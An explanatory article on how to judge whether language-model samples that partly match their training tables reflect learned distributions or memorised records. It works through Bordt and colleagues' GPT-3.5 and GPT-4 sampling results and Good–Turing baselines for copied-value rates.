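# Learning or memorisation? How to read language-model samples that partly match their training data

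## What is the difference between learning a distribution and storing records?

A language model computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Its training text often includes tables, such as census extracts, medical measurements or passenger lists, and a model trained on a table can generate rows in the same format. Some of these rows copy real ones exactly, and others match a real row in all but a few columns. It matters whether such a partial match comes from general patterns in the table or from stored rows, because the rows may describe real people and because a model that has stored a test's data will score too well on that test.

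An invented census table has ten columns. One real row describes a married man of 41 from the United States who finished high school, works 40 hours a week in sales for a private company, earns at most $50,000 and has the survey weight 187,204 (a number that the census office attaches to each respondent). The model generates a row with the same first nine values but the weight 203,518. The nine matches alone don't show whether the model stored this man's row, because most of those values are common and tend to occur together. A model that had learned the population's distribution well could generate them even if his row weren't in its training data.

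A *record* is one row of a table, or one passage of text, treated as a single training example. A *feature* is a column of the table, and a *feature value* is a record's entry in that column. A *partial match* is a generated record that shares some but not all of its content with a training record.

### How a language model writes a record

Language models work on tokens, which correspond roughly to words, with rarer words split into several tokens. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, put the usual vocabulary at 30,000 to 250,000 tokens. Training such a model on a table requires first turning the records into text. Borisov, Seßler and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models are Realistic Tabular Data Generators*, wrote each record as a string of short clauses ("Age is 39, Education is Bachelors") and trained an existing language model further on the result. They shuffled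 the clauses, since columns have no natural order. The trained model can therefore start from any subset of the values and fill in the rest.

Generation goes one token at a time. The model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; the sampling program picks one, appends it, and the cycle repeats until the record is complete. The probability of the whole record is the product of the steps:

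p(w₁, …, wⱼ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wⱼ | w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". A setting called temperature controls the picking. A low temperature concentrates the picks on the likeliest tokens and a high one spreads them out. Low temperatures will thus tend to produce more common values, and so more partial matches, with no change at all in what the model has stored.

Researchers use the same mechanism to probe a model. They supply the beginning of a training example, the *prefix*, and look at how the model continues it, the *suffix*. For a table the prefix can be the first few values of a record, or several whole records in the order of the file. It is tempting to call the suffix memorised whenever the model gives it a high probability. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, use Bayes' rule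 to show why that is too quick:

P(suffix | prefix) = P(suffix) × P(prefix | suffix) / P(prefix)

The left side can be large because the fraction on the right is large, meaning that this suffix goes with this prefix in particular, or because the suffix is common everywhere. In the paper's example, a model may well continue "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that is a stock placeholder name. With the largest models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier criteria labelled as memorised were consistent with the suffix simply being common.

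### Marginal, conditional and joint distributions

A toy table makes the statistical terms concrete. Suppose that a population follows these rules. Half the people have Education = School and half have Degree. People with School are Clerks with probability 0.8 and Managers otherwise; for people with Degree the odds are reversed. Clerks have Low income with probability 0.8, Managers have High income with probability 0.8. Each person also has a random four-digit Number, unrelated to anything else. The training table holds four people from this population:

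| Record | Education | Occupation | Income | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | School | Clerk | Low | 4817 |
| 2 | School | Clerk | Low | 2093 |
| 3 | Degree | Manager | High | 7750 |
| 4 | Degree | Clerk | Low | 3368 |

The *marginal distribution* of a feature gives the probability of each of its values, ignoring the other features. In the population, Income is Low half the time. A *conditional distribution* gives the probabilities when some other values are fixed. Among Clerks, Income is Low 80% of the time. The *joint distribution* gives the probability of every combination of values. School, Clerk and Low occur together with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, but if the three features were independent, with the same marginals, the probability would be 0.125. A language model that writes a record one value at a time multiplies conditional probabilities in the same way, so if it gets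 every conditional right, it gets the joint distribution right too.

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable a value is. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible value. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. Education has an entropy of 1 bit. The first three columns together have about 2.4 bits, less than the 3 bits they would have if they were unrelated. Number alone has 13.3 bits, so nearly all the uncertainty in a record is in that column, which is important for reading matches.

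### Knowledge, learning and memorisation

Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, distinguish three things that a language model may have taken from a dataset:

- **Knowledge** is information about the dataset, such as who collected it and when, the names of the features, their legal values, or the character that separates entries in the file.
- **Learning** is the ability to do tasks that depend on the true joint distribution, for instance predicting one value of a record from the others.
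- **Memorisation** means that the model holds more information about the records in the dataset than anyone could get by sampling from the true distribution.

In the toy case, a model with knowledge alone can list the four columns and give Low and High as the possible incomes. A model that has learned the distribution will continue "School, Clerk" with Low about 80% of the time. When the prompt is "School, Clerk, Low", each four-digit Number has one chance in 10,000, however well the model has learned the distribution. If the model keeps producing 4817 or 2093, it must have been trained on those records.

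A test for memorisation should compare a model's output with the true distribution, because checking whether the output occurs in the training data is not enough. Platzer and Reutterer (2021), in *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data*, argue that an identical match is neither necessary nor sufficient for a leak. Real datasets contain duplicates, so a faithful synthetic dataset should repeat real records at about the same rate, and even a generator that picks values at random will eventually produce any given record. Comparing with the true distribution accounts for both kinds of match. If someone who knew the distribution perfectly could predict a record equally well without seeing it, the model's success is not evidence that it saw the record. Only accuracy beyond that level counts. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) make the same point about random variables,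 whose outcomes nobody can consistently reproduce without having seen them.

A raw success rate means little unless one knows the entropy of what the model reproduced. Bordt and colleagues contrast two well-known datasets. OpenML Diabetes holds glucose levels, blood pressures and other partly random measurements, so consistent reproduction of even a few records is strong evidence of memorisation. Iris, a table of flower measurements, has many near-duplicate records, so a model can complete some of them by chance or by prediction. The same caution applies to single values. On the census dataset Adult Income, they found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 filled in some features significantly better than random draws from the marginal distribution would. One of these features is a numerical code for education, which directly follows the column that gives education in words, so a model that has learned the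 code can fill it in without having stored any records. The paper lists other ways a model can produce a valid completion, including transfer from similar datasets and general skill at prediction.

The definition can miss memorisation of predictable content. A model might have stored the values School, Clerk and Low from record 1, but a good guesser would write the same values, so the storage leaves hardly any trace in the output. Such memorisation is difficult to tell from learning, perhaps impossible from samples alone. Tiwari and colleagues review alternatives, including definitions that compare models trained with and without the record, and others based on compression, which measure memorisation as an amount of information.

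In practice, nobody has the true distribution outside toy examples. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) explains that training uses only the *empirical distribution*, in which each training record has equal weight and everything else has probability zero, while the goal is to learn the unknown distribution behind it. A model can therefore score well on the training data either by learning that distribution or by storing records. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) gives the extreme example of a model that places a small bell curve on each training point. As the curves narrow, the model comes closer to repeating the training set, and its score on the training data (the likelihood) rises without limit.

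The toy table has a milder version of the problem. All three Clerks in it have Low income, though one Clerk in five in the population has High income. A model that never generates a Clerk with High income has learned a chance pattern in the table's four records. Such patterns weaken with more data. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025), a theoretical study of a type of generator used mostly for images, notes that with enough samples the empirical and true distributions merge, and memorising and generalising become the same thing.

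A model can both learn a distribution and store records. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* collects evidence that networks can learn the common structure of their data and also store its oddities, sometimes without making their other predictions worse. Storing the exceptions may even help, since a model that treats the penguin as a special case doesn't have to distort what it has learned about birds in general. So the question of whether a model has learned or memorised usually makes more sense for particular records and values than for the model as a whole.

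### Four reference generators

Four imaginary generators, all far simpler than a language model, are useful as fixed points. The *true sampler* draws fresh records from the population and never looks at the training table. The *row copier* picks a training record at random and repeats it. The *column copier* fills each column separately, with a value picked at random from that column of the training table. The *near-copier* picks a training record and changes one value, in a column chosen at random, to some other value that the column allows. For the toy population one can work out how often their output matches the training table:

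| Generator | Repeats a whole training record | Shares at least 3 of 4 values with a training record | Number occurs in the training table |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sampler | 0.01% | 72% | 0.04% |
| Row copier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Column copier | 22% | 79% | 100% |
| Near-copier | about 0% | 100% | 75% |

The row copier is pure memorisation, yet its column frequencies and correlations match those of the training data. Meehan and colleagues point out that it would pass most standard tests of generative models, because those tests measure whether generated and real data are similar overall. The column copier produces only real values but doesn't preserve the relationships between columns. 37.5% of its records pair a Clerk with High income or a Manager with Low, compared with 20% in the population. It also repeats whole training records 22% of the time by chance, because the table is so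 small; with many columns this would almost never happen. The near-copier almost never repeats a record, so a check for exact copies would miss it, even though everything it produces is a training record with one alteration.

Platzer and Reutterer built datasets similar to these two copiers. They drew 50,000 records with replacement from a training set, then swapped each value for one from a different record with a probability that they varied from 10% to 90%. At 10% the result is close to the near-copier, and at 90% it is close to the column copier. On Adult Income, the frequencies within single columns differed from those in the training data by about 0.5% at every swap probability (in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences). For combinations of three columns, the difference grew from 3.0% to 13.9% as the swap probability rose.

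A real language model could do both. For example, it might approximate the true distribution fairly well on most records but copy a handful that it saw many times.

### Why a match needs held-out records beside it

In the table above, 72% of the true sampler's records share at least three of four values with some training record, even though the true sampler has stored nothing. Matches of three out of four are therefore normal for this population. With real data there is no true sampler, but *held-out records*, which come from the same source and which the model did not train on, are a good substitute because they are fresh draws from the true distribution. A model's partial matches can be interpreted only by comparing them with the matches expected of held-out records.

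There are two ways to make the comparison, and they can give different results. Meehan and colleagues test whether generated records are closer to the training data than held-out records are. The alternative is to test whether generated records are closer to the training data than to the held-out records. A generator might always write School, Clerk, Low and then a random number, roughly as a well-trained model would at a low temperature. Each of its records matches records 1 and 2 in three values, so it scores 100% where held-out records score 72%, and the first comparison wrongly suggests copying. But its records would match a second table from the same population equally well, apart from chance differences. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, demonstrate this failure with a simulated model that has no access to its training set and only concentrates where data are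 dense. Their version of the rule is that a model without memorisation may favour the distribution of its training data but cannot favour particular training items over held-out ones drawn in the same way. The second comparison therefore seems safer.

This test needs the right held-out records. Platzer and Reutterer split the data at random into equal halves, because a larger table offers more chances of a close match. For a language model trained on public web text, there is often no such split, because the whole file was online. Bordt and colleagues instead compared each real record with the other real records in the same dataset, as a baseline for the rows that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated. On Adult Income, records share an average of 12.7 of their 15 values with the closest other real record.

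The match on nine of the man's ten values therefore looks less remarkable. Those nine are predictable, and the one that differs is his survey weight, which a model could hardly have guessed. If the generated row had repeated his survey weight of 187,204 and got his marital status wrong, nine values would still match, but the case for a stored record would be strong.

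## What did GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produce when asked for rows of well-known datasets?

Bordt and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for rows of public datasets and compared the answers with the real rows. On one dataset, more than half the answers were exact copies, while on another, almost all of GPT-3.5's answers were new combinations of values. Yet on every dataset in the comparison, nearly all the individual values appeared in the corresponding column of the real data. The experiment used 2023 versions of the two models, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, so its results are historical.

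### Asking for a row without showing one

Bordt and colleagues had the same access as any paying user: they could send prompts and read replies, but they couldn't see the training data or the probabilities that the models gave to each token. Simply asking the models was unreliable. In an ordinary chat, GPT-4 replied that it didn't know the column names of FICO, a credit dataset, but both models listed the names once the prompt contained worked examples of the task. This is called *few-shot* prompting, and chat models often need it to produce the intended kind of answer in the right format.

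The experiment used *zero-knowledge prompting*, in which all the example rows come from other datasets that the model is known to have seen. A row from the dataset under test would give away some of its values, and the model could imitate that row without using anything from its training. The examples usually came from Iris, Wine, Adult Income, Kaggle Titanic (a passenger list) and California Housing. When one of these five was under test, a row from OpenML Diabetes took its place.

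Each example in the prompt gives a dataset's name, its column names and one row written as "feature = value" pairs. The prompt ends with the name and columns of the dataset under test, and the model has to supply the row. One printed answer for Kaggle Titanic is a Mr Rossmore Edward Abbott, aged 16, with ticket C.A. 2673 and a fare of 20.25. In the real file, a Mrs Stanton Abbott has the same ticket and fare, which no one could guess from the column names.

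The name "zero-knowledge" is slightly too strong, because column names carry information. Someone who had never seen California Housing could still work out that a column called "longitude" should hold numbers around −120. But the results on unfamiliar datasets suggest that the models can infer little from column names alone. Spaceship Titanic came out after the models' training data ended, and Pneumonia, a set of hospital records, has never been public. For both, the models failed to give values in the right format. FICO, which people can download only after signing an agreement, fell in between, with rows in the right format but incorrect correlations.

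The prompt opens with an instruction that includes the sentence "You provide random samples from different datasets." Taken literally, a random sample from a dataset is one of its rows, so a model that could recall the whole file would follow the instruction perfectly by behaving like the row copier. A copied row here therefore doesn't show that the model would also copy when asked for invented data. But a low rate of copying is more informative than it would be under a prompt that asked for something new.

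### What temperature does to the samples

California Housing describes districts by their longitude, latitude, median income and seven other features, so one can plot the generated districts on a map. Bordt and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5 at several temperatures. At low temperatures, the points clustered around the most common location. As the temperature rose, they spread out and came to resemble the real map, and at high temperatures some fell where the dataset has no districts.

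Low-temperature samples are still useful for a simpler check. A model that has learned each column separately, but not the relationships between columns, should still give the highest probability to each column's most common value. Bordt and colleagues therefore compared the most common generated values with the most common real ones. On public datasets, the two matched surprisingly often for both models, though the samples rarely reproduced the finer details of a column's distribution. Averages were close but not exact, with a mean age of 28.8 in the Titanic samples and 30.3 in the data.

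The figures on copying all come from samples drawn at temperature 0.7. To compare correlations, the experimenters drew 1,000 samples per dataset. A temperature of 0.7 makes common values somewhat more likely to appear than they would at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

### The results

For three datasets, Bordt and colleagues report how many samples copy a whole row, along with two measures of partial matching. The *best match* of a sample is the largest number of feature values it shares with any one real record. The *copied-value rate* is the share of generated values that also occur in the same column of the real data, whether or not the values in a sample come from the same record.

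| Dataset and model | Whole rows copied | Average best match | Average best match without the copied rows | Average best match of real rows with other real rows | Copied-value rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenML Diabetes, GPT-3.5 | 52.7% | 7.8 of 9 | about 6.5 | not reported | 99.90% |
| OpenML Diabetes, GPT-4 | 53.3% | 7.3 of 9 | about 5.4 | not reported | 99.94% |
| Adult Income, GPT-3.5 | 0.0% | 13.3 of 15 | 13.3 | 12.7 | 99.74% |
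| Adult Income, GPT-4 | 11.4% | 13.7 of 15 | about 13.5 | 12.7 | 99.79% |
| California Housing, GPT-3.5 | 0.1% | 3.1 of 10 | 3.1 | 3.07 | 99.53% |
| California Housing, GPT-4 | 10.4% | 4.4 of 10 | about 3.8 | 3.07 | 99.64% |

The column without copied rows isn't in the paper but follows from its figures. If a share c of the samples are exact copies of rows with n columns, and the other samples have an average best match of m, then

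reported average = c × n + (1 − c) × m

and one can solve for m. For GPT-4 on California Housing, this gives (4.4 − 0.104 × 10) / 0.896, or about 3.8. The adjustment is worth making because a few perfect matches can pull up the average and make the remaining samples look closer to real records than they are.

"Copied" here means only that the output matches the public file of a dataset. OpenAI hasn't published what it trained the models on, so we can only infer that they saw that file, or pages quoting it, in training.

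### Diabetes

The OpenML Diabetes result is the easiest to interpret. Both models must have stored rows of this table, because the true sampler would almost never produce all nine values of a real patient, let alone in half its attempts. The columns include partly random measurements and a score for family history of diabetes given to three decimal places.

The other half of the samples is harder to judge. GPT-3.5's uncopied rows share about 6.5 of their 9 values with some real patient. They may be stored rows with a few errors, much like the near-copier's output, or patients in this table may tend to resemble each other. A baseline would help to decide, but the paper gives none for Diabetes. GPT-4 copied slightly more rows than GPT-3.5 but had a lower average match, so its uncopied rows are further from the real ones. Ranking the two models by rows copied therefore gives the opposite order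 to ranking them by average match.

The copying rate also doesn't show how many different patients the models reproduced. About 530 copies in 1,000 samples could be 530 patients or far fewer, repeated many times. Separate tests, in which the models had to complete rows from random places in the file, indicate that they had memorised more than a few famous rows.

### Adult Income and the census weight

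None of GPT-3.5's samples from Adult Income is an exact copy of a real row, but on average a sample matches some real row in 13.3 of its 15 values. That is close to the near-copier, which would always match 14.

Most of the agreement arises because the table's values vary so little. Of the first ten people in the file, all have a capital loss of zero, seven have a capital gain of zero and eight come from the United States. Such similar records match each other in most columns whether they are real or generated, which is why real rows already reach 12.7. Bordt and colleagues therefore interpret the 13.3 as a sign of low entropy in the data, and hence of learning.

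This seems mostly right, though 13.3 is still higher than 12.7, and the figure for GPT-4's uncopied rows is higher still. The excess may not come from stored rows, since the temperature of 0.7 also raises the number of partial matches. The paper has no comparison with held-out records that could separate the two explanations, so we can't tell which accounts for the extra half a value or so.

The lack of exact copies has a different cause, the fnlwgt column, which holds the survey weight (187,204 for the married man in the invented table). The weight has almost no correlation with the other columns, so nothing else in a record helps to predict it. It is also close to unique, as Bordt and colleagues count about two different weights for every three rows. Both models consistently failed to give the right weight for a person, including in all 250 attempts of a separate completion test. A sample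 can therefore match somebody in all 14 other columns and still not count as a copy, so an exact-copy check on this dataset mainly measures whether the model has stored the weights.

The copied-value rates show that the models reproduced real survey weights instead of making them up. Of all the values GPT-3.5 generated for Adult Income, 0.26% don't occur in the real column. The weight is one column in 15, so even if all of these values were weights, they would make up only 15 × 0.26%, or 3.9%, of the generated weights. At least 96% of GPT-3.5's weights are therefore real weights from the census file. Made-up numbers would match far less often, because the column contains only around 21,600 different weights, most of them five- or six-digit numbers.

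The models could evidently reproduce real weights but not put them in the right rows. The paper doesn't list which weights came up, but a few familiar ones may account for most of them. A printed run of the completion test with a later version of GPT-4 suggests this, because it contains 234,721, the weight of the fourth person in the file, more than once.

### Why GPT-4 kept repeating the first ten rows

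GPT-4 copied 11.4% of its Adult Income samples and 10.4% of its California Housing samples, while GPT-3.5 copied next to none. Bordt and colleagues found that the copies were largely repeats of the first ten rows of each file. Adult Income has 32,561 rows in its training file and California Housing has 20,640, so a generator that copied rows at random, as the row copier does, would almost never pick one of the first ten. If all of GPT-4's copies had come from those ten rows, each would have appeared an average of ten or eleven times in 1,000 samples.

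Bordt and colleagues hypothesise that the opening rows of popular datasets appeared far more often in the models' training data than later rows did. Analysts often begin by printing the first few rows of a table with the Python command head(), and many notebooks on the web include that output. A web search for the opening rows of a popular dataset therefore often finds them, whereas a search for rows from the middle doesn't. The hypothesis also fits other research in which language models memorise text that occurs repeatedly in their training data.

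GPT-4's copies on these two datasets are thus good evidence that it stored the top of each file, but little evidence that it stored the rest. It would be badly wrong to read the 10.4% as the share of California Housing that GPT-4 memorised. When asked to complete random rows of either file, neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 got any right in 250 attempts.

Exact copies of the ten opening rows don't fully explain GPT-4's higher average best match on California Housing. Without them, the average is still about 3.8, compared with 3.07 for real rows. Imperfect copies of those ten rows and the temperature may each explain some of the remaining difference, but the two effects can't be separated using the published figures.

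### California Housing: new combinations of old values

GPT-3.5's samples from California Housing are the strongest evidence for learning in the experiment. Only 0.1% of them copy a row. Their average best match is 3.1 of 10, almost the same as the 3.07 for real districts, so by this measure a generated district is no closer to the file than a real one is. The row copier would score 10 and the near-copier 9, so neither could produce this result.

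Still, 99.53% of the values are in the file. In 1,000 samples of ten values each, about 47 values don't appear in the real columns. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to build new, plausible combinations of features but copies the individual values from the training data. On this reading, the same record shows both memorisation of values and learning of how they go together.

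The column copier would also produce new combinations made entirely of real values, but GPT-3.5 differs from it because the correlations in its samples match those in the data. The conclusion depends on this difference. It also assumes that the real values were copied, which isn't obvious. Many values are common enough that any good sampler would produce them, so whether 99.53% is surprising depends on the rate expected without copying.

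In the later conference version of the study, Bordt and colleagues keep only the California Housing figures and present them as evidence that GPT-3.5 can draw novel random samples from a dataset it has seen, without further training on it. They describe the samples as not copied from the training data, which is true of whole rows. The two versions use the same measurements but differ in emphasis, depending on whether one counts whole rows or individual values.

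Language models may be able to produce plausible combinations of values without having seen the dataset. In *Do You Really Need Public Data?*, Hod, Rosenblatt and Stoyanovich (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other language models write records from only the columns' names, types and permitted ranges. Classifiers trained with privacy protection did substantially better if they were first trained on these invented records, especially when real data were scarce. So general knowledge about the world can supply at least some of the relationships between columns. For California Housing, the correlations matched so closely that exposure to the dataset seems a likelier source than general knowledge, but the combinations alone can't establish this.

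### Has anyone repeated this on newer models?

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the sampling table with models from 2025 or 2026. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since Bordt and colleagues put the price of replicating everything in the conference version at about $1,000, and sampling was a small part of that. They also released their software. Its page on the Python package index (PyPI), *Testing Language Models for Memorization of Tabular Datasets*, demonstrates the sampling function with GPT-4o but gives no copying rates for that model.

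Researchers have instead repeated and extended the other tests in the study. In *Detection of Large Language Model Contamination with Tabular Data*, Ronval, Dupont and Nijssen (2025) examined 15 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on datasets that included Adult Income and California Housing. They found more signs of exposure in larger and more closed models, and in most model families the newer versions showed more than the older ones. Gemini 1.5 often declined to answer where Gemini 1.0 had passed a test, which they attribute to added filters. Such filters would also complicate a repeat of the sampling experiment, because a model that had stored the rows could still show a low copying rate.

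Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, ran the completion tests on six open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS. None completed a row of Adult Income, which agrees with the older result for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The paper doesn't include free sampling.

*Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) comes closer because it had GPT-4o write rows of a heart-disease dataset. It treats the fact that fields such as ST_Slope and RestingECG appear verbatim as a sign of memorisation. That is better evidence of knowledge about the dataset than of memorised rows. The paper doesn't report best matches or a baseline of real rows.

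In February 2026, *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* still cited the work on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence that language models have memorised standard tables. It also reviewed five papers on language models for tabular data, all of which used public datasets, and found that none had checked whether the models had been trained on those datasets.

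## What does it show when nearly every generated value occurs in the training data?

More than 99.5% of the values that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated occurred in the same column of the real data. Most columns of a table like Adult Income have few possible values, so even a model that had stored nothing could score above 90%, and the high rate alone does not prove copying. Bordt and colleagues reported no held-out baseline for the copied-value rate, but one can be estimated from the training table, because the number of values that occur only once indicates how often a new record should contain a value not already in the table.

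### One rate per column

The copied-value rate can also be worked out for each column separately. If cⱼ is the rate in column j, the overall rate is the average over the d columns:

C = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_d) / d

The baseline is the rate the true sampler would reach. For marital status this is 100%, since a table of 10,000 people will contain every valid value. For a column of precise measurements it can be far lower, because many new people will have a measurement that nobody in the table has.

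### How often should a new value appear?

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a simple estimate while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If N₁ is the number of values that occur exactly once among the n rows (the *singletons*), then

probability of a new value ≈ N₁ / n

and the true sampler's expected copied-value rate is about 1 − N₁/n. Statisticians call this expected rate the sample coverage, the term that *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) uses.

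Leaving out one row at a time shows why the estimate works. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) shows that this approach is equivalent to the estimate. Each time, we remove a row and treat its value as a fresh draw. The draw counts as new only if the value was a singleton, because otherwise another row still contains it. Repeating this for all n rows gives N₁ new values in n attempts.

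The algebra is short. A value with probability p occurs exactly once in n independent draws with probability n·p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over all values and dividing by n gives

E[N₁] / n = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The right-hand side is the probability that a new draw has a value that did not appear in n − 1 earlier draws. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, gives the same identity. The estimate is therefore exact on average for a table one row shorter than the real one, which hardly matters with thousands of rows. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n. For 10,000 rows, that is a typical error of at most 0.8 percentage points.

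With very few rows, the estimate can be badly off. The toy table has one Manager among four people, so the formula predicts that a quarter of fresh draws will have a new occupation. But the population has only two occupations, and both are in the table. If the documentation lists a column's legal values and the table contains them all, the expected rate is 100% and no estimate is needed.

The formula also assumes that rows are independent. *Forking* checked it on running text, using about 50 million tokens to predict how often known contexts would have new continuations in another 49 million. The estimate followed the pattern closely but was too low overall, perhaps partly because words in a text are not independent. Rows in a table can also depend on each other. Families on the Titanic often shared a ticket, so a ticket number may occur three times even though a new family would nearly always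 have a new number. Counting singletons then understates how many new values to expect, so the baseline for copying is too high.

### A small excess in the average can hide a large one

Suppose a table has 10,000 rows and ten columns. Nine columns are categorical, each with an expected rate of 1. The tenth is numeric and has 6,000 singletons, so its expected rate is 1 − 6,000/10,000 = 0.4. The true sampler's average rate is then (9 × 1 + 0.4) / 10 = 94%.

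If a model scores 99.5%, only slightly above this baseline, its numeric column must have a rate of at least 10 × 0.995 − 9 = 0.95, because no categorical column can exceed 100%. The model therefore gives a new number in at most 5% of its records, whereas the true sampler would do so in 60%.

One can also estimate how much of the numeric column the model copied outright. If it copies a share q of the values and draws the rest as the true sampler would, its rate is c = q + (1 − q)h, where h is the expected rate. Solving for q gives

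q = (c − h) / (1 − h)

which is 0.55/0.6, or about 92%, in the example. The dilution gets worse as tables get wider. With 99 categorical columns and one such numeric column, the expected average is 99.4%, so even a model that copied every single value would exceed it by only 0.6 points. The rates should therefore be reported column by column.

The same count works for part of a column. The number of singletons above $100,000, divided by n, estimates how often a fresh draw should bring a new income above that amount. Feldman and colleagues prove that this estimate is accurate for a range fixed in advance. It can fail if the analyst picks the range after looking at the same data, although the error stays small when the possible choices are simple enough.

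### A baseline for the GPT-3.5 samples

Bordt and colleagues don't give the number of singletons in any column, but they do print the share of distinct values for two of them. This is enough for a bound. If D of the n values are distinct, every value that isn't a singleton takes up at least two rows, so n ≥ N₁ + 2(D − N₁), and therefore

N₁ / n ≥ 2D / n − 1

| | Adult Income: survey weight | OpenML Diabetes: family-history score |
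|---|---|---|
| Distinct values per 100 rows | 66.48 | 67.32 |
| Rows with a singleton, at least | 33.0% | 34.6% |
| True sampler's rate in this column, at most | 67.0% | 65.4% |
| GPT-3.5's rate in this column, at least | 96.1% | 99.1% |
| True sampler's average over all columns, at most | 97.8% | 96.2% |
| GPT-3.5's average over all columns | 99.74% | 99.90% |

Each lower bound for GPT-3.5 assumes that all its new values fell in that column. Even so, its rates in both columns are far above what the true sampler would reach. The estimate for Diabetes is less precise because the table has only 768 rows, but an error of about three points would not change this conclusion.

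The complete copies among the Diabetes samples must contain real scores, so the uncopied samples are more informative. New scores can occur in at most 0.9% of all samples, or 1.9% of the uncopied ones, so at least 98% of the uncopied samples contain a score from the real file. GPT-3.5 had evidently stored the scores, but a generator that filled each column separately could produce the same result.

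The main reservation is that a temperature of 0.7 raises the copied-value rate even if the model has stored nothing. Counting the generated records whose value occurs exactly once in the table can separate this effect from memorisation. The combined probability of these singleton values is the *singleton mass*, and its Good–Turing estimate is 2N₂/n, where N₂ is the number of values that occur exactly twice. If the numeric column in the worked example has 1,000 values that occur twice, the true sampler should produce a singleton in about 20% of its records, while a generator that copies values at random from the column does so in 60%. A low temperature usually lowers the share below 20%, because singletons tend to be rare in the population too. Nobody seems to have published this figure for language models.

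A high rate doesn't show how many different values a model has stored, either. Nnona (2026) ran several of Bordt and colleagues' tests on Gemini 3.6 Flash in *CoRTeC*, a paper on generating private synthetic data. Given the start of the Adult Income file, the model reproduced rows 2 to 25 exactly, including the survey weights. In a control that generated 1,000 rows from the column names alone, about 700 were copies of the file's first 25 rows. Those copies alone give the weight column a copied-value rate of about 70%, above the true sampler's maximum of 67%, but they contain at most 24 of the roughly 21,600 different weights in the file. It would help to report the number of distinct copied values next to the rate.

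### The rate cannot distinguish copied rows from copied columns

For the toy population, one can work out the copied-value rates of all four reference generators:

| Generator | Education, Occupation and Income | Number | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sampler | 100% | 0.04% | 75.0% |
| Row copier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Column copier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Near-copier | 100% | 75.0% | 93.8% |

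The row copier repeats people's entire records and the column copier ignores which values belong together, but both score 100% in every column. This would be true for any table. Shuffling each column of the row copier's output separately gives what the column copier produces, and no copied-value rate changes, because the rate doesn't depend on which values share a row.

The near-copier has a lower copied-value rate than the column copier, although each of its records is a real person's record with one alteration. Ranking generators by this rate can therefore place one that leaks nearly complete records below one that leaks only isolated values.

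*The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* suggests evaluating table generators against a trivial one, such as one that resamples the training data. For the copied-value rate, that comparison gives only the ceiling of 100%. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful because it gives the level above which the rate starts to indicate copying.

### Rounding, formats and outside knowledge

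Whether two values count as equal depends on how they are compared. The Titanic answer about Mr Abbott gives his age as 16.0, while the file writes such ages as 16. The answer's value is new if the comparison is between strings of text, but a copy if it is between numbers. Bordt and colleagues used their samples to check whether a model could reproduce the format of a dataset's values, and describe that check as similar to the copied-value rate. A high rate on categorical columns may therefore show only that the model writes "Never-married" the way the file does.

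Rounding changes the baseline. If rounding reduced the singletons in the worked example from 6,000 to 500, the expected rate would rise from 40% to 95%. Copying could then raise the rate by at most 5 percentage points, which would be hard to detect. It is best to compare values and count singletons at the file's full precision.

The relationships between columns depend much less on the exact digits. When Bordt and colleagues altered at least one digit in every non-zero number, changing each number by about 1%, logistic regression (a standard statistical classifier) was still 86% accurate on Adult Income and 78% accurate on Diabetes. A file altered this way could serve as a rough substitute for held-out records. If the generated numbers occur far more often in the original column than in the altered one, the model probably stored the original digits. But the comparison is misleading for columns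 with many round numbers, because the alteration changes common values that any good sampler would repeat.

A model may also produce matching values from what it learned from other sources. Longitudes in California span about ten degrees, so at two decimal places there are only around 1,000 possible values, and the 20,640 rows of California Housing will include most of them. A model that had learned the state's boundaries elsewhere could generate longitudes that mostly occur in the column without having been trained on the file. The baseline already allows for this because the expected match rate in such a column is high.

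A high copied-value rate is harder to interpret when the table lists real people or places. A model trained on a complete passenger list from another source could generate many real ticket numbers. If the table is a random sample of the passengers, this doesn't raise the rate above the baseline, because the model would also generate ticket numbers that aren't in the table. But if the table includes every passenger, it contains all the real ticket numbers, so a high rate can't show whether the model learned them from this table or from another source.

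### Is a copied value memorised?

Bordt and colleagues use definitions that support both answers. Legal values count as knowledge, but parts of records that a model reproduces perfectly, "possibly to all decimal places", count as memorisation.

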